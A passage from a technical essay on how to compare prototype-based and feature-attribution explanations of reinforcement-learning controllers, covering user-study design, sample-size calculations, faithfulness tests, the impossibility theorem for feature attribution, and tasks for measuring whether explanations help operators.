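ProtoX, the imitator by Ragodos and colleagues, can supply the exemplars. It needs only recordings of a controller's states and actions, and their experiments used 30,000 state-action pairs. It first trains an encoder to recognize similar states. For each recorded state, it picks one state close in time with the same action, one close in time with a different action, and one much further away in time. Training brings the same-action state closer to the recorded state than the different-action state, and keeps the two dissimilar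 states apart.

This encoder mainly captures visual similarity. ProtoX then freezes it and adds a linear layer, A, which can bring together states that look different but call for the same action, such as the pipe and the hole in Super Mario. A penalty on ‖AᵀA − I‖² keeps A close to distance-preserving, so that it doesn't undo what the encoder learned. ProtoX then adds up weighted similarities for each action, much as PW-Net does, and predicts the action with the highest total. It computes similarity as exp(−0.05 × distance). Like Shared-PW-Net, it regularly replaces its trained prototypes with the nearest recorded states, here every 25 rounds. It also merges duplicates, which reduced 350 prototypes to 17 on one Super Mario level.

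In tests on four games, ProtoX predicted the agent's action 93% to 96% of the time. It was less accurate at flip points, when the agent changes its action, scoring 84% in Pong and 87% in Seaquest. People are especially likely to want an explanation at these moments. Ragodos and colleagues used a single random seed and ran no user study, so it's unclear how stable these figures are or how much the cases help a reader. A fair comparison should include ProtoX's wrong predictions, because its users would encounter them in practice.

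For a fair comparison, ProtoX should imitate the prototype controller rather than the original. Participants in both case-based groups then see the same commands, but only one group sees the cases that produced them. ProtoX shows single states, so it is better compared with PW-Net than with a wrapper that shows whole days, and both methods should show the same number of cases. ProtoX also chooses from a list of actions, so an engineer would have to change its output and training penalty before using it on seven continuous voltage commands.

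Ragodos and colleagues sometimes overlay an importance map on a prototype. They make the map by masking patches and measuring how much the similarity changes. For a Super Mario agent that never jumped, the map suggested that only the sky mattered to the match. Such maps help find faults, but they add a feature explanation to the prototype, so they don't belong in a comparison of the two forms.

An attention-based controller can supply the built-in feature explanation. (Ragodos and colleagues cite an example by Mott and colleagues from 2019.) Its attention weights αᵢ aren't contributions in themselves, but if a linear layer turns the weighted sum of the voltages' encodings zᵢ into the command, an engineer can split the command exactly:

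> command = Σᵢ αᵢ (w · zᵢ) + b

Here w and b are the last layer's weights and constant. Each term is a signed contribution in the same units as the command. The terms separate the contributions of different buses only if the encodings don't mix information between buses. Even then, the other voltages affect αᵢ, because the attention weights must sum to 1. Kenny's CW-Net also has its explanations built in, but its concepts are neither inputs nor recorded cases, so it can't replace attention here.

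The attention-based controller is a different controller, so comparing its explanations directly with PW-Net's would bring back the original problem. Running SHAP and ProtoX on both controllers solves this.

| Controller | Built-in explanation | Post-hoc features | Post-hoc cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PW-Net | Its own prototypes | SHAP | ProtoX |
| Attention-based | Contributions of the weighted inputs | SHAP | ProtoX |

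In the top row, comparing PW-Net's prototypes with ProtoX's cases shows whether it helps that the controller used the cases. In the bottom row, comparing the attention contributions with SHAP does the same for features. Comparing ProtoX with SHAP shows the effect of the explanation's form (cases or features), because both methods are post-hoc.

The closest existing design is for image classifiers. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) had people do the same task with a post-hoc heat map, a built-in heat map and two kinds of built-in prototypes. The study included no post-hoc exemplars, so it can't show whether built-in exemplars help more than post-hoc ones. Each method also explained a different model.

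### Time, effort and controls

All groups should see the same recorded cases and the actions the controller took. The exemplar group also sees which cases the controller matched, and the SHAP group also sees the SHAP scores. Hase and Bansal used a similar baseline. Their participants predicted the model's output for new examples after studying 16 examples without explanations, and again after studying the same 16 with explanations. The improvement estimates what the explanations added, though studying the examples a second time might help by itself. A separate group that studies them twice without explanations would show how much the repetition helps.

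Explanations also take different amounts of time to read. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the average study lasted 6.9 minutes for the post-hoc heat map and 13.6 minutes for ProtoPNet's prototypes. People who spend twice as long may do better because they look harder at the picture, or worse because they get tired. The experimenter can set a time for each question, using a pilot study to make sure nearly everyone in every group can finish. *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* instead fixed its explanations at seven terms. This works when both explanations are lists of terms, but seven recorded days take much longer to read than seven scores.

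Both methods should get the same number of pilot rounds and hours of design work. If someone picks prototypes by hand, someone should also choose a sensible baseline for SHAP, group redundant meters and give the sensors readable names. Alternatively, both sides can rely on automatic methods. Vamshi and Yang found that people slightly preferred hand-picked prototypes to automatically selected ones for every driving action except acceleration, so hand-picking may give exemplars a small advantage. Tuning should use different situations from the final test.

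Four control groups show which part of an explanation helps. A group with no explanation shows how well people can predict the controller's actions from the situation alone. Kim and colleagues used random guessing as the baseline instead, because they hid the names of the bird species, so a prediction without an explanation would have given participants no useful information. Random guessing is too low a baseline for a driving policy, since most people can predict without an explanation that a car will turn at a bend.

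Another group gets random attributions, made by shuffling the real SHAP scores among the inputs. The scores keep their sizes and their total, so the display looks equally detailed. If this group does as well as the SHAP group, any benefit from the real scores didn't come from showing people which inputs mattered.

Random exemplars serve the same purpose for exemplar-based explanations. They should come from recorded cases with a similar command, because a case with the opposite command would be an obvious mismatch. Vamshi and Yang's user study had no group that saw random exemplars. One group saw images of prototypes, while the other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Pictures of ordinary driving might have helped people notice an unusual road even if the controller had never used them.

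The last control group gets plain nearest neighbours, meaning the recorded states whose raw readings are closest to the current ones. Choosing them doesn't involve the controller. If they help as much as PW-Net's prototypes, the grid company can search its archive for similar days and keep the original controller, with no loss of reward.

### Situations and tasks

An explanation may help people in ordinary conditions but mislead them in strange ones, so the test needs both. Vamshi and Yang showed participants 20 driving scenes, ten familiar and ten with new road types and red obstacles. The car drove safely in all the familiar scenes and failed in all the unfamiliar ones, so someone who rated every odd-looking scene as unsafe would have been right each time without understanding the controller. A better set of 20 would have five successes and five failures in each group. Similarly, Hase and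 Bansal balanced their examples so that people couldn't predict the model's output just by knowing the right answer.

The experimenter should use the raw readings or a known cause, such as a cable failure, to decide which situations are unfamiliar. Using PW-Net's similarities instead would guarantee that its low scores marked unfamiliar situations correctly. The sample also needs enough flip points, because if a command hardly changes from one step to the next, people can score well by predicting that it will stay the same.

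Three tasks cover the main uses. For all of them, running the controller gives the correct answer.

| Task | Whose strength it tests |
|---|---|
| Which of four voltages, if set to its average, would change customer 7's command most? | Attribution |
| In which of four other situations would the controller send the most similar commands? | Exemplars |
| In a new situation, will the controller raise, hold or lower its command to customer 7? | Neither by design |

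People should answer questions about situations that the explanations did not include. Otherwise, the SHAP group could work out the command by adding the scores to the baseline, and the exemplar group could do so by adding up the prototypes' contributions. Hase and Bansal kept the explained and tested situations separate for this reason. They also required an answer to every question, because an explanation that covers only a few situations can look very accurate if people skip questions about the others.

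### How many people

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a rise in correct predictions from 60% to 70%. With a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), the number of independent judgements in each group is

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 353

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the significance level and the power. The middle bracket is the combined variance of right-or-wrong answers in the two groups, and 0.1 is the difference to be detected.

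But 20 judgements from one person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

> design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9
>
> people per group = 353 × 2.9 / 20 ≈ 52

Asking each person more questions doesn't help much. With 40 judgements each, the design effect rises to 4.9 and the experimenter still needs 44 people per group. The correlation between judgements by the same person matters far more. If it is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the number of people needed per group at 20 judgements each rises to 119, so a pilot study should estimate the correlation first.

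Existing studies are smaller than this example requires. Vamshi and Yang had 25 people per group, *xSRL* had 30 per condition, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) compared 37 people who received explanations with 33 who didn't. Under the assumptions above, 25 people per group could reliably detect a difference of about 14 percentage points but not 10. (Vamshi and Yang used a five-point rating, so this is only a rough guide to their study.)

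In Kim and colleagues' main task, individual scores on correctly classified birds had standard deviations of roughly 30 percentage points for three of the four methods. With a standard deviation of 30, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 141 people per group. Kim and colleagues had 50 participants per study, which would be almost enough with the standard deviation of 18 implied by the example above.

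The six explanations in the table of controllers and the four control groups make ten groups, which would require 520 people at 52 per group. At the $12 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid, 45-minute sessions would cost about $4,700. If the study made three planned comparisons and divided the significance level among them to limit false positives, it would need 69 people per group. Testing whether the effect of timing differs between cases and features would require about twice the original 52 per group, because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four groups instead of two.

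No distribution company employs 520 operators of one network, so the full design is more practical for a driving task that ordinary people understand. A smaller study with operators could give each person several kinds of explanation in varying order and compare that person's scores across them. Adding participants doesn't make up for using too few scenes. If all 520 judge the same 20 scenes, the result may depend on those scenes, so different participants should see different samples of scenes.

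### Does a common task favour one side?

A sceptic could say that no task is neutral, because asking which voltage matters favours SHAP, asking which situations are alike favours exemplars, and even predicting the next command may favour whichever explanation suits the chosen controller. Hase and Bansal's results give this view some support, since LIME helped on tabular data while prototypes helped people predict the effect of editing an input. The prototype result also suggests that it is risky to guess in advance which task favours which method, because feature attribution seems better suited to questions about edited inputs.

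Reporting each task separately prevents the experimenter from deciding the winner by choosing how to average. Suppose exemplars lead by 15 points on their own task and trail by 10 on the attribution task. They lead by 2.5 points overall if the tasks are weighted equally, but trail by 2.5 if the attribution task counts for 70% of the total. Separate results let a buyer weight the tasks to match the operators' work, for example by how often they look for faulty sensors and how often they check whether the controller has misread the day.

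Whoever chooses the tasks still influences the comparison, even if the results for each task are reported separately. Three tasks that all involve faulty sensors, for example, would favour attribution. Each extra task also adds another chance of a false positive, so the experimenter should name the tasks and the main comparisons before collecting data. Someone outside the team, preferably an operator, could choose the tasks from records of decisions that people had to make. If each type of explanation does better on the task that suits it, there is no overall winner, and the buyer still has to decide which task matters more.

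## Testing whether an explanation is true of the controller

An explanation can help people even if it is false. Suppose a controller cuts generation at noon because of a clock signal, but its display shows a recording of a sunny day to explain each command. Operators will predict the next command well on most days, so the explanation would do well in a user study. To find out whether the controller uses what the explanation cites, an engineer has to change an input, a weight, a stored case or the simulated world, and check whether the effect is the one the explanation implies.

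### Deleting inputs and scrambling weights

A deletion test hides the inputs one at a time, starting with the one with the highest attribution score, and records the controller's output after each removal. If the ranking is right, the output should move quickly towards its baseline value. An insertion test starts with every input hidden and restores the highest-scoring ones first. If the ranking is right, the output should recover quickly.

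The first section's attribution for customer 7 gave the last bus's voltage a score of 0.45 and the halfway voltage 0.10. Suppose, consistent with those scores, that the command is 0.45 when only the last bus's voltage is known and 0.10 when only the halfway voltage is known.

| Hidden first | Nothing hidden | One hidden | Both hidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last bus | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
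| Halfway | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Hiding the last bus first gives the lower average, so the attribution ranked the two voltages correctly. A random order would average 0.31, and a ranking is worth showing only if its average is lower.

The test checks the order of the scores but not their sizes. Scores of 0.30 and 0.25 would also have passed. Inputs that lower the command need a separate test, because hiding them raises the command and can mask the effect of hiding the others.

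A more serious weakness is that the engineer must again choose how to represent an absent input. If the attribution and the test both replace absent inputs with values from any hour, both rely on the controller's behaviour at inputs that never occur, and the attribution can pass because both are wrong in the same way. Using a different replacement in the test, such as stretches of data from real days, makes this less likely.

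A randomisation check replaces the controller's learned weights with random numbers, often one layer at a time, and computes the attribution again. If the attribution map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the controller learned, and may only be tracing edges in the picture. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) cites *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) as evidence that some attribution methods may not track the model's behaviour. Passing the check proves little, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

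The same check works for exemplars. An engineer can scramble the encoder and see which recorded days the wrapper then matches. If they are mostly the same days as before, the resemblance was already present in the raw voltages, and the match is little evidence of what the controller learned.

### Changing the simulator's state

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested saliency maps on controllers in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, some years after researchers had begun testing them on image classifiers. They first surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps from other runs of the game. Some claims were untestable. For example, it is hard to think of an observation that would refute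 the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues suggest stating such a claim in three parts: the object that the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour this is supposed to produce. An experimenter can then alter the object and check whether the map and the behaviour change as the claim implies.

"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" tests three types of saliency map, based on gradients, blurring and the masking of whole objects. The tests change the state of the game rather than the picture, because blurring or masking pixels can produce a frame that the game would never draw, and the network's output for such a frame may mean little. The experiments use Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position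 of every object before the game draws the frame.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a tunnel through the wall, which seems to support the popular idea that agents learn to aim the ball through tunnels. If the highlight reflects that strategy, it should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues found that it instead depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, weakening when they shifted the bricks left and strengthening when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

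Amidar is a maze game in which the player avoids enemies. Saliency maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player, so the agent might have been using the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward changed in all four cases, usually because the agent died early, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to the original. Correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

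The last experiment tested the impression that enemies near the player are more salient. Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer and further away and found no detectable effect, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04. They also say that 1,000 frames of ordinary play show no correlation, which is slightly too strong, because the correlation for one of the five enemies was −0.28 and highly significant. This shows why experiments are useful, since the data from ordinary play supported the impression for that enemy but moving it did not.

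Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't establish them. This is fair, though their results undermine people's interpretations of the maps more than the maps themselves. For example, an agent may respond to a tunnel on the right of the screen but ignore one on the left, in which case a highlight that fades as the tunnel moves left is correct. In Amidar, the maps correctly indicated that the agent used the score, since tampering with the score changed its reward, but they didn't show how the agent used it. The experiments covered only two games and one training algorithm.

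Studies since then have varied in how they test explanations. In the 2025 studies described earlier, Beechey and colleagues checked their Minesweeper attribution only with further attributions, while Hu and colleagues tested their scores by intervening on the training data.

For the voltage controller, the right intervention depends on the claim being tested. To test whether the controller responds to the meter at the last bus, the engineer should overwrite that one reading, as a faulty sensor would. To test whether it responds to surplus solar power at the end of the line, the engineer should raise customer 7's solar output and let the power-flow simulation compute every voltage. Moving the clock from noon to evening would be a poor way to lower solar output, because customers' demand would change too. Atrey and colleagues call this a fat-hand intervention, meaning one that also changes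 another relevant variable.

### Recorded states and continued runs

An engineer can alter a recorded state and compute only the new command, or let the simulation continue from the altered state, so that the controller reaches states that were never recorded. The Breakout and enemy experiments compared maps of altered frames, while the Amidar score experiment let the agent play on for up to 1,000 steps.

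The results can be very different. Suppose that hiding the last bus's voltage at noon lowers the command to customer 7 from 0.60 to 0.10. A test on recorded states measures only that change, and repeating it through a recorded afternoon might show a large effect at every step. If the simulation continues after a single hidden reading, the voltage rises for fifteen minutes, then the controller receives the higher readings and cuts generation more. The effect may be gone by one o'clock. If the reading stays hidden all afternoon, the batteries may fill early and leave the controller in a situation that did not occur in training.

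Tests on recorded states suit claims about a single command, because everything else stays the same. Claims about behaviour or outcomes need continued runs, which include the controller's reactions to its own altered commands. For a fair comparison, the altered and unaltered runs should have the same weather and demand.

Continued runs are also harder to interpret. When an Amidar agent died before step 1,000, Atrey and colleagues carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero, so the later averages partly reflect how many agents were still alive. They also warn that repeated interventions don't work well on agents with a memory, because the memory can retain the effects of earlier changes.

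### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Attribution scores are commonly used to infer how the output would respond if one input changed within a small range around its present value, such as whether the command to customer 7 rises or falls as the last bus's voltage goes from 1.04 to 1.05. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than guessing at this task.

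The theorem applies to methods with two properties. Completeness is another name for efficiency, the rule about what the scores must add up to. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function and its own baseline values. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The baseline includes some values outside the small range in question.
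- The possible models include every function that has the behaviour in question within the range and consists of two straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Now take any rule for deciding between "rises" and "falls" from the scores alone. Let specificity be the rule's chance of being right about a model that rises, in the worst case, and let sensitivity be the same for a model that falls. Then

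> specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0. No rule based on the scores can guarantee more.

A controller with a single input shows why. Completeness forces the input's score to equal the output minus the baseline average. If two controllers both send 0.60 at a voltage of 1.047 and both average 0.05 over the baseline, both get a score of 0.55. Their scores are the same even if one would send a higher command at 1.048 and the other a lower one. The proof extends this to many inputs by changing the model's behavior far from the present reading until the scores reach any chosen value.

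So a positive score doesn't guarantee that raising the input raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the input has no effect on the output. The theorem doesn't show that Shapley values are false. In the example, 0.55 is the correct difference from the baseline, and the error is using it to infer how the output responds to changes in the input.

The theorem also allows some uses of attribution. Most attribution methods are correct for linear models, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. An engineer with other knowledge of the controller may be able to draw conclusions that the attribution scores alone don't support.

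Marginal averaging fits the definition of linearity, but conditional averaging does not always fit it. In the earlier example of two meters that always agree, conditional averaging broke the definition by giving half the credit to a meter the controller never used. That is no reason to prefer conditional averaging for this task, because with a single input the two averages are identical and the argument above applies to both.

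Bilodeau and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the problem is not limited to worst cases. The sign of the score is wrong more than a quarter of the time for a family of very simple curves with one randomly drawn coefficient. They also trained ten networks, none of them controllers, on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. On almost all the datasets, SHAP was close to random guessing, both at predicting the direction of the output's response and at finding inputs to which the output was sensitive. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

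Their advice is to query the model directly. If the engineer knows a limit on how fast the output can change, random queries can reveal whether the output depends on an input, with no false alarms. In their example, the limit is one unit of output per unit of input, and the queries must detect a 1% change in output within a 5% change in input. With one input, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting the dependence in five queries. With ten inputs varied together, the same task takes about 20,000 queries. For one voltage and one command, the engineer can run the controller at twenty voltages between 1.04 and 1.05 and plot the commands.

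*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features fail even on extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated features, while scores for whole groups can succeed. It presents this impossibility result as bleaker than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, which it calls unsurprising because it concerns complex models. However, the models in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof need only a few linear pieces. The *Sum-of-Parts* result is another reason to score redundant meters as a group when voltages along a line are closely correlated.

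### Four claims behind an exemplar

An operator who sees a recorded case beside a command may believe any of the following:

- The listed similarities and weights are the sum that the controller computed.
- The recorded case resembles the present one in a way that a person would recognize.
- The cases on the screen are enough to fix the command.
- The original controller, which the wrapper imitates, had the same reasons.

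Only the claim about the sum holds by construction, and only for the controller that issues the commands. It is easy to check. In the earlier driving example, the two contributions on the screen should add up to the steering command of 0.88. If the car received a different command, either the screen is wrong or something changed the command afterwards.

The picture displayed with a prototype may not match it, because the wrapper computes the sum from stored vectors and never uses the recordings. An engineer could attach a photograph of a roundabout to the right-turn vector without changing any command. To test for a mismatch, the engineer can feed the displayed case back through the encoder and the projection. Its distance to the stored vector should be zero, which gives a similarity of 9.2 with the constant used earlier. A lower similarity means that the wrapper's builders either never replaced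 the trained vector with a real case or displayed the wrong case.

Human ratings can test whether the encoder's similarity measure agrees with human judgment. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, tested six image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures (prototypes), along with one unsupervised method. They showed people the prototypes that mattered most to each decision, each beside the region it had matched. People saw two matches at a time and could accept either, both or neither. Over 1,984 pairs, they accepted 43% of the matches from the best method, TesNet, and 40% of those from ProtoPNet, which uses the same similarity formula as PW-Net.

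In a separate test, people found 95% of TesNet's prototypes acceptable on their own, so they usually understood the recorded case. The main problem was that they didn't understand why the classifier had matched it to the new picture.

People might rate a controller's matches higher or lower than an image classifier's. Ratings could be higher because people can compare whole driving scenes rather than patches of feathers. They could be lower because a good controller should sometimes match situations that look different, such as the pipe and the hole in Super Mario. A match with a low rating may therefore still be true of the controller, but people will probably misunderstand it unless the screen also explains what the two situations have in common. Raters should judge whether the situations call for the same action, as well as whether they look alike.

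### Do the cited cases fix the decision?

Screens usually show only the best few matches. Soria and colleagues tested whether these are enough to guarantee the prediction. They define an abductive latent explanation as a set of facts about the input's latent representation such that every input for which those facts hold must get the same class. The explanation is minimal if removing any fact breaks this guarantee.

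Their example is an invented classifier that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first bird | Similarity, second bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
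| **Total score** | | | **emperor 47, royal 115** | **emperor 137, royal 115** |

The best match doesn't determine the class, even though it is the usual explanation for the classifier's output. The royal beak is the best match for both birds, with a similarity of 8 each time, but the classifier labels the first bird a royal penguin and the second an emperor.

Adding the second-best match is enough to make the classification certain. If the royal beak has a similarity of 8 and the emperor neck patch has 3, the other three similarities can't exceed 3. In the worst case for royal, the emperor beak and the black back both reach 3 and the royal crest is 0, which gives scores of 81 for emperor and 95 for royal. The explanation was incomplete without the low similarity to an emperor prototype, which a screen that lists only evidence in favour of the decision would leave out.

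Soria and colleagues also use geometry to infer more from each fact. If an input is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the input must be at a distance between 4 and 6 from the second. Their algorithm adds facts until the class is certain, then removes any that are unnecessary.

Soria and colleagues applied this to ProtoPNet classifiers on seven image datasets. ProtoPNet normally shows about ten prototypes. When they added prototypes in order of similarity, the average number needed was 8.8 for handwritten digits, 25 for car models, 239 for bird species and 897 for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The average exceeded ten on every dataset except the digits. They conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations are misleading. The averages don't establish this, because a few pictures that need hundreds of prototypes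 can pull an average above ten. For correctly classified cars the average was 12.3, so ten may well have been enough for many of them.

The number depends heavily on the design of the classifier. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L_2*, extended the method to other prototype-based classifiers. For the bird species, they found these averages:

| Classifier | Prototypes needed, on average | Standard deviation |
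|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 218 |
| Gaussian version of ProtoPNet | 95 | 211 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | 44 |
| TesNet | 58 | 156 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 38 |

PIP-Net needs few prototypes because most of its weights are zero and none is negative, so most prototypes can't affect a given class. The standard deviations for PIP-Net, TesNet and the Gaussian version are more than twice their averages, which suggests that a minority of pictures need far more prototypes than the rest.

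A less demanding test is to delete every prototype except the ten best matches and see whether the class changes. This sets the other similarities to zero instead of letting them take any value that the explanation allows. Davoodi and colleagues ran this test on the bird species. ProtoPNet kept most of its decisions with relatively few prototypes, although the formal test suggests that it needs hundreds. ProtoPool kept only 12% of its decisions with ten of its 202 prototypes and 39% with 100. So ProtoPNet's ten best matches usually reproduce its decision but don't guarantee it.

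All these results come from image classifiers. A controller with continuous commands has no class to guarantee, so we can instead ask how much the command could vary and still be consistent with what the screen shows. In the car example, suppose the screen shows only the best match, a right turn with a similarity of 1.61. The left-turn similarity could then be anything from 0 to 1.61, and the steering anything from 0.92 (almost full right) to 0 (straight ahead). Showing both similarities fixes the steering at 0.88.

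The large numbers may not carry over to controllers either. If the voltage wrapper has three prototypes, an operator has only three similarities to read. The geometric shortcuts are harder to transfer because they need all distances to be in one space. The voltage wrapper meets this requirement with its shared encoder, but PW-Net gives every prototype its own projection.

### From one step to a whole window

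If the original controller stays in charge and the wrapper only explains it, small disagreements between the two add up over time. Suppose they agree on 99% of steps and that disagreements are independent. The chance that they agree throughout a window of 100 steps is

> 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Nearly two windows in three therefore contain at least one command that the wrapper would not have sent. For 90% of windows to match at every step, per-step agreement would have to be 99.9%. Borzillo and colleagues measured 89% for PW-Net in Pong. At that rate, ten steps in a row would all match only about 31% of the time.

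Real disagreements are probably not independent. If 100 windows of 100 steps contain 100 disagreements, average agreement is 99% per step whether all the disagreements fall in one window or one falls in each. The first case leaves 99 windows with full agreement and the second leaves none, so a vendor should report agreement over whole windows as well. ProtoX's lower accuracy at flip points suggests that disagreements may cluster there. For continuous commands, the vendor also has to state how large a difference still counts as agreement.

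This calculation assumes that both controllers receive the same recorded states. If the wrapper takes over, the two controllers' states may soon diverge, and reward and violations then matter more than agreement.

Even a wrapper that agrees perfectly with the original may produce its commands for different reasons. The two versions of Beechey and colleagues' road-sign car make the same turn for different reasons, and hiding the arrow reveals the difference. An engineer can compare a wrapper and its original in the same way, by altering a state and checking whether both commands change by similar amounts. PW-Net is more likely to pass this test because it shares the original's encoder. The temporal wrapper can fail it when the engineer alters earlier steps in its window, because the original never reads those steps.

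### Why no single score covers both

Deletion tests can't rank SHAP against PW-Net on a single faithfulness scale, because the test for attribution removes inputs, while the test for exemplars removes cases from the library. PW-Net's design guarantees a perfect result on the second test. In the toy controller from an earlier section, removing day A lowers the score by exactly 4.605, because that is the term day A contributed. The match would be just as exact if day A looked nothing like today. The second test can't be applied to SHAP, which has no cases to remove.

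Conversely, an engineer could apply the input test to PW-Net by highlighting the readings or pixels that make the present case similar to a prototype. But this highlighting is itself a feature attribution. The engineer has to choose a baseline, and the similarity is the output of a neural network, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to its Shapley values as much as to those of a command. If the highlighted prototype fails the test, the highlighting could be wrong rather than the match.

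The way software draws the highlight can also mislead. Davoodi and colleagues found that the rectangles ProtoPNet draws around a matched region sometimes include part of the bird when the match is really with the background, so they outlined the strongest part of the match instead.

Reporting the tests separately is more useful. An attribution's report should give the deletion and state-intervention results, and an exemplar's report should give the results for each of the four claims. Two of those four, the sum and the agreement with the original controller, are quick to compute for any wrapper, so a vendor has no good reason to leave them out.

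### When an approximation is good enough

These results do not prove that post-hoc explanation is always unsound. SHAP computes its scores from the model's own outputs, and the scores must add up to one of those outputs. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that a separate mechanism constructs post-hoc explanations, with no formal connection to the original model. That may be true of some imitators, but SHAP does have such a connection, although it supports fewer conclusions than people tend to draw.

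Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that an approximation can justify belief if people check it properly. Scientists routinely learn from models they know are false in some respects, and a reliable method can justify a belief even if nobody can follow every step inside it. On this view, Rudin is right that a post-hoc explanation must depart from the model somewhere, but the explanation can still justify belief if its users know where. Oh adds that an interpretable model also simplifies, though it simplifies the world rather than another model.

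The argument requires that the explanation lead to predictions that could turn out false. People using the explanation must state when it holds, acknowledge its simplifications and relate it to what is already known about the subject. They must also validate the method for the particular task, since general-purpose methods are often unreliable.

Oh's example is a study of pancreatic tissue by Klein and colleagues. Their best model relied mainly on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures to distinguish patients with type 2 diabetes, rather than on the insulin-producing beta cells emphasized in most accounts of the disease. The researchers then turned what the attribution maps suggested into measurements, such as the distance in micrometres between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells, and tested these statistically, adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

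This success is harder to repeat with a controller. Klein and colleagues wanted to learn about diabetes, and they could check their ideas against the tissue even if the maps misrepresented the model. An operator who wants to know why a controller cut generation is asking about the model itself, so a true fact about voltage networks would not answer the question. The comparison with interpretable models does not help either if a prototype controller is in charge, because its sum is the calculation that chose the command, not an approximation of it. Oh limits the argument to supervised learning for scientific discovery, explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, and gives no measurable standard for how good an approximation has to be.

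The conditions still make a good checklist for an attribution. Suppose SHAP suggests that the last bus's voltage is the main reason the controller cuts customer 7's generation on sunny middays. The engineer could limit the claim to hours when that voltage is above 1.03 and the network has no faults, and predict that replacing the reading with its all-hours average will at least halve the command in nine cases out of ten. The engineer could then test this on a few hundred simulated middays that weren't used to produce the attribution. If the prediction holds, the operator has good reason to believe the claim within those limits, even though the explanation is post-hoc. If it fails, the engineer should withdraw the claim, even if it sounded sensible.

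## Testing what each explanation lets its reader do

An explanation can describe the controller accurately without helping an operator supervise it. Researchers measure this benefit with tasks that range from giving an opinion to taking over a running system. The harder tasks are better evidence of whether an explanation would help in a control room, but few studies use them.

### Five tasks, from weakest to strongest

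The weakest test is to ask people how clear, satisfying or trustworthy an explanation is. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings measure only people's opinions, not whether the explanation works for a given problem. They want researchers to measure observable behaviour and use ratings as a complement. Hase and Bansal's classifier study supports this, because people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* has separate hypotheses about whether people answer correctly and how they experience the explanations. The first is that explanations help its 70 participants recognize the causes of an agent's failures. The other three are that explanations make participants more satisfied, raise their trust and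 reduce their mental effort.

Asking people to predict the next action measures simulatability, which is how well someone given the explanation can predict what the controller will do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people saw part of an agent's trajectory and predicted its next action. They then read a written explanation, marked any errors they noticed in it, and predicted again. With the explanations the paper proposes, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times those in the three comparison conditions, which were two other kinds of explanation and no explanation. Multiplying the odds by 4 would raise a 50% chance of being right to 80%. These explanations were neither exemplars nor attributions, but the result shows that the task can be used to detect a useful explanation.

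The task can also be too easy. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people saw states from the video game Ms. Pacman together with a decision tree and had to infer which action the tree would choose. Anyone who follows the branches correctly will get the answer, so the score measures how readable the tree is, not whether people learned anything they could use without it.

Predicting failure in unfamiliar situations is harder, because people have to know which situations the controller can handle. To choose the better of two controllers, people have to judge whole runs, in which one odd command may not matter.

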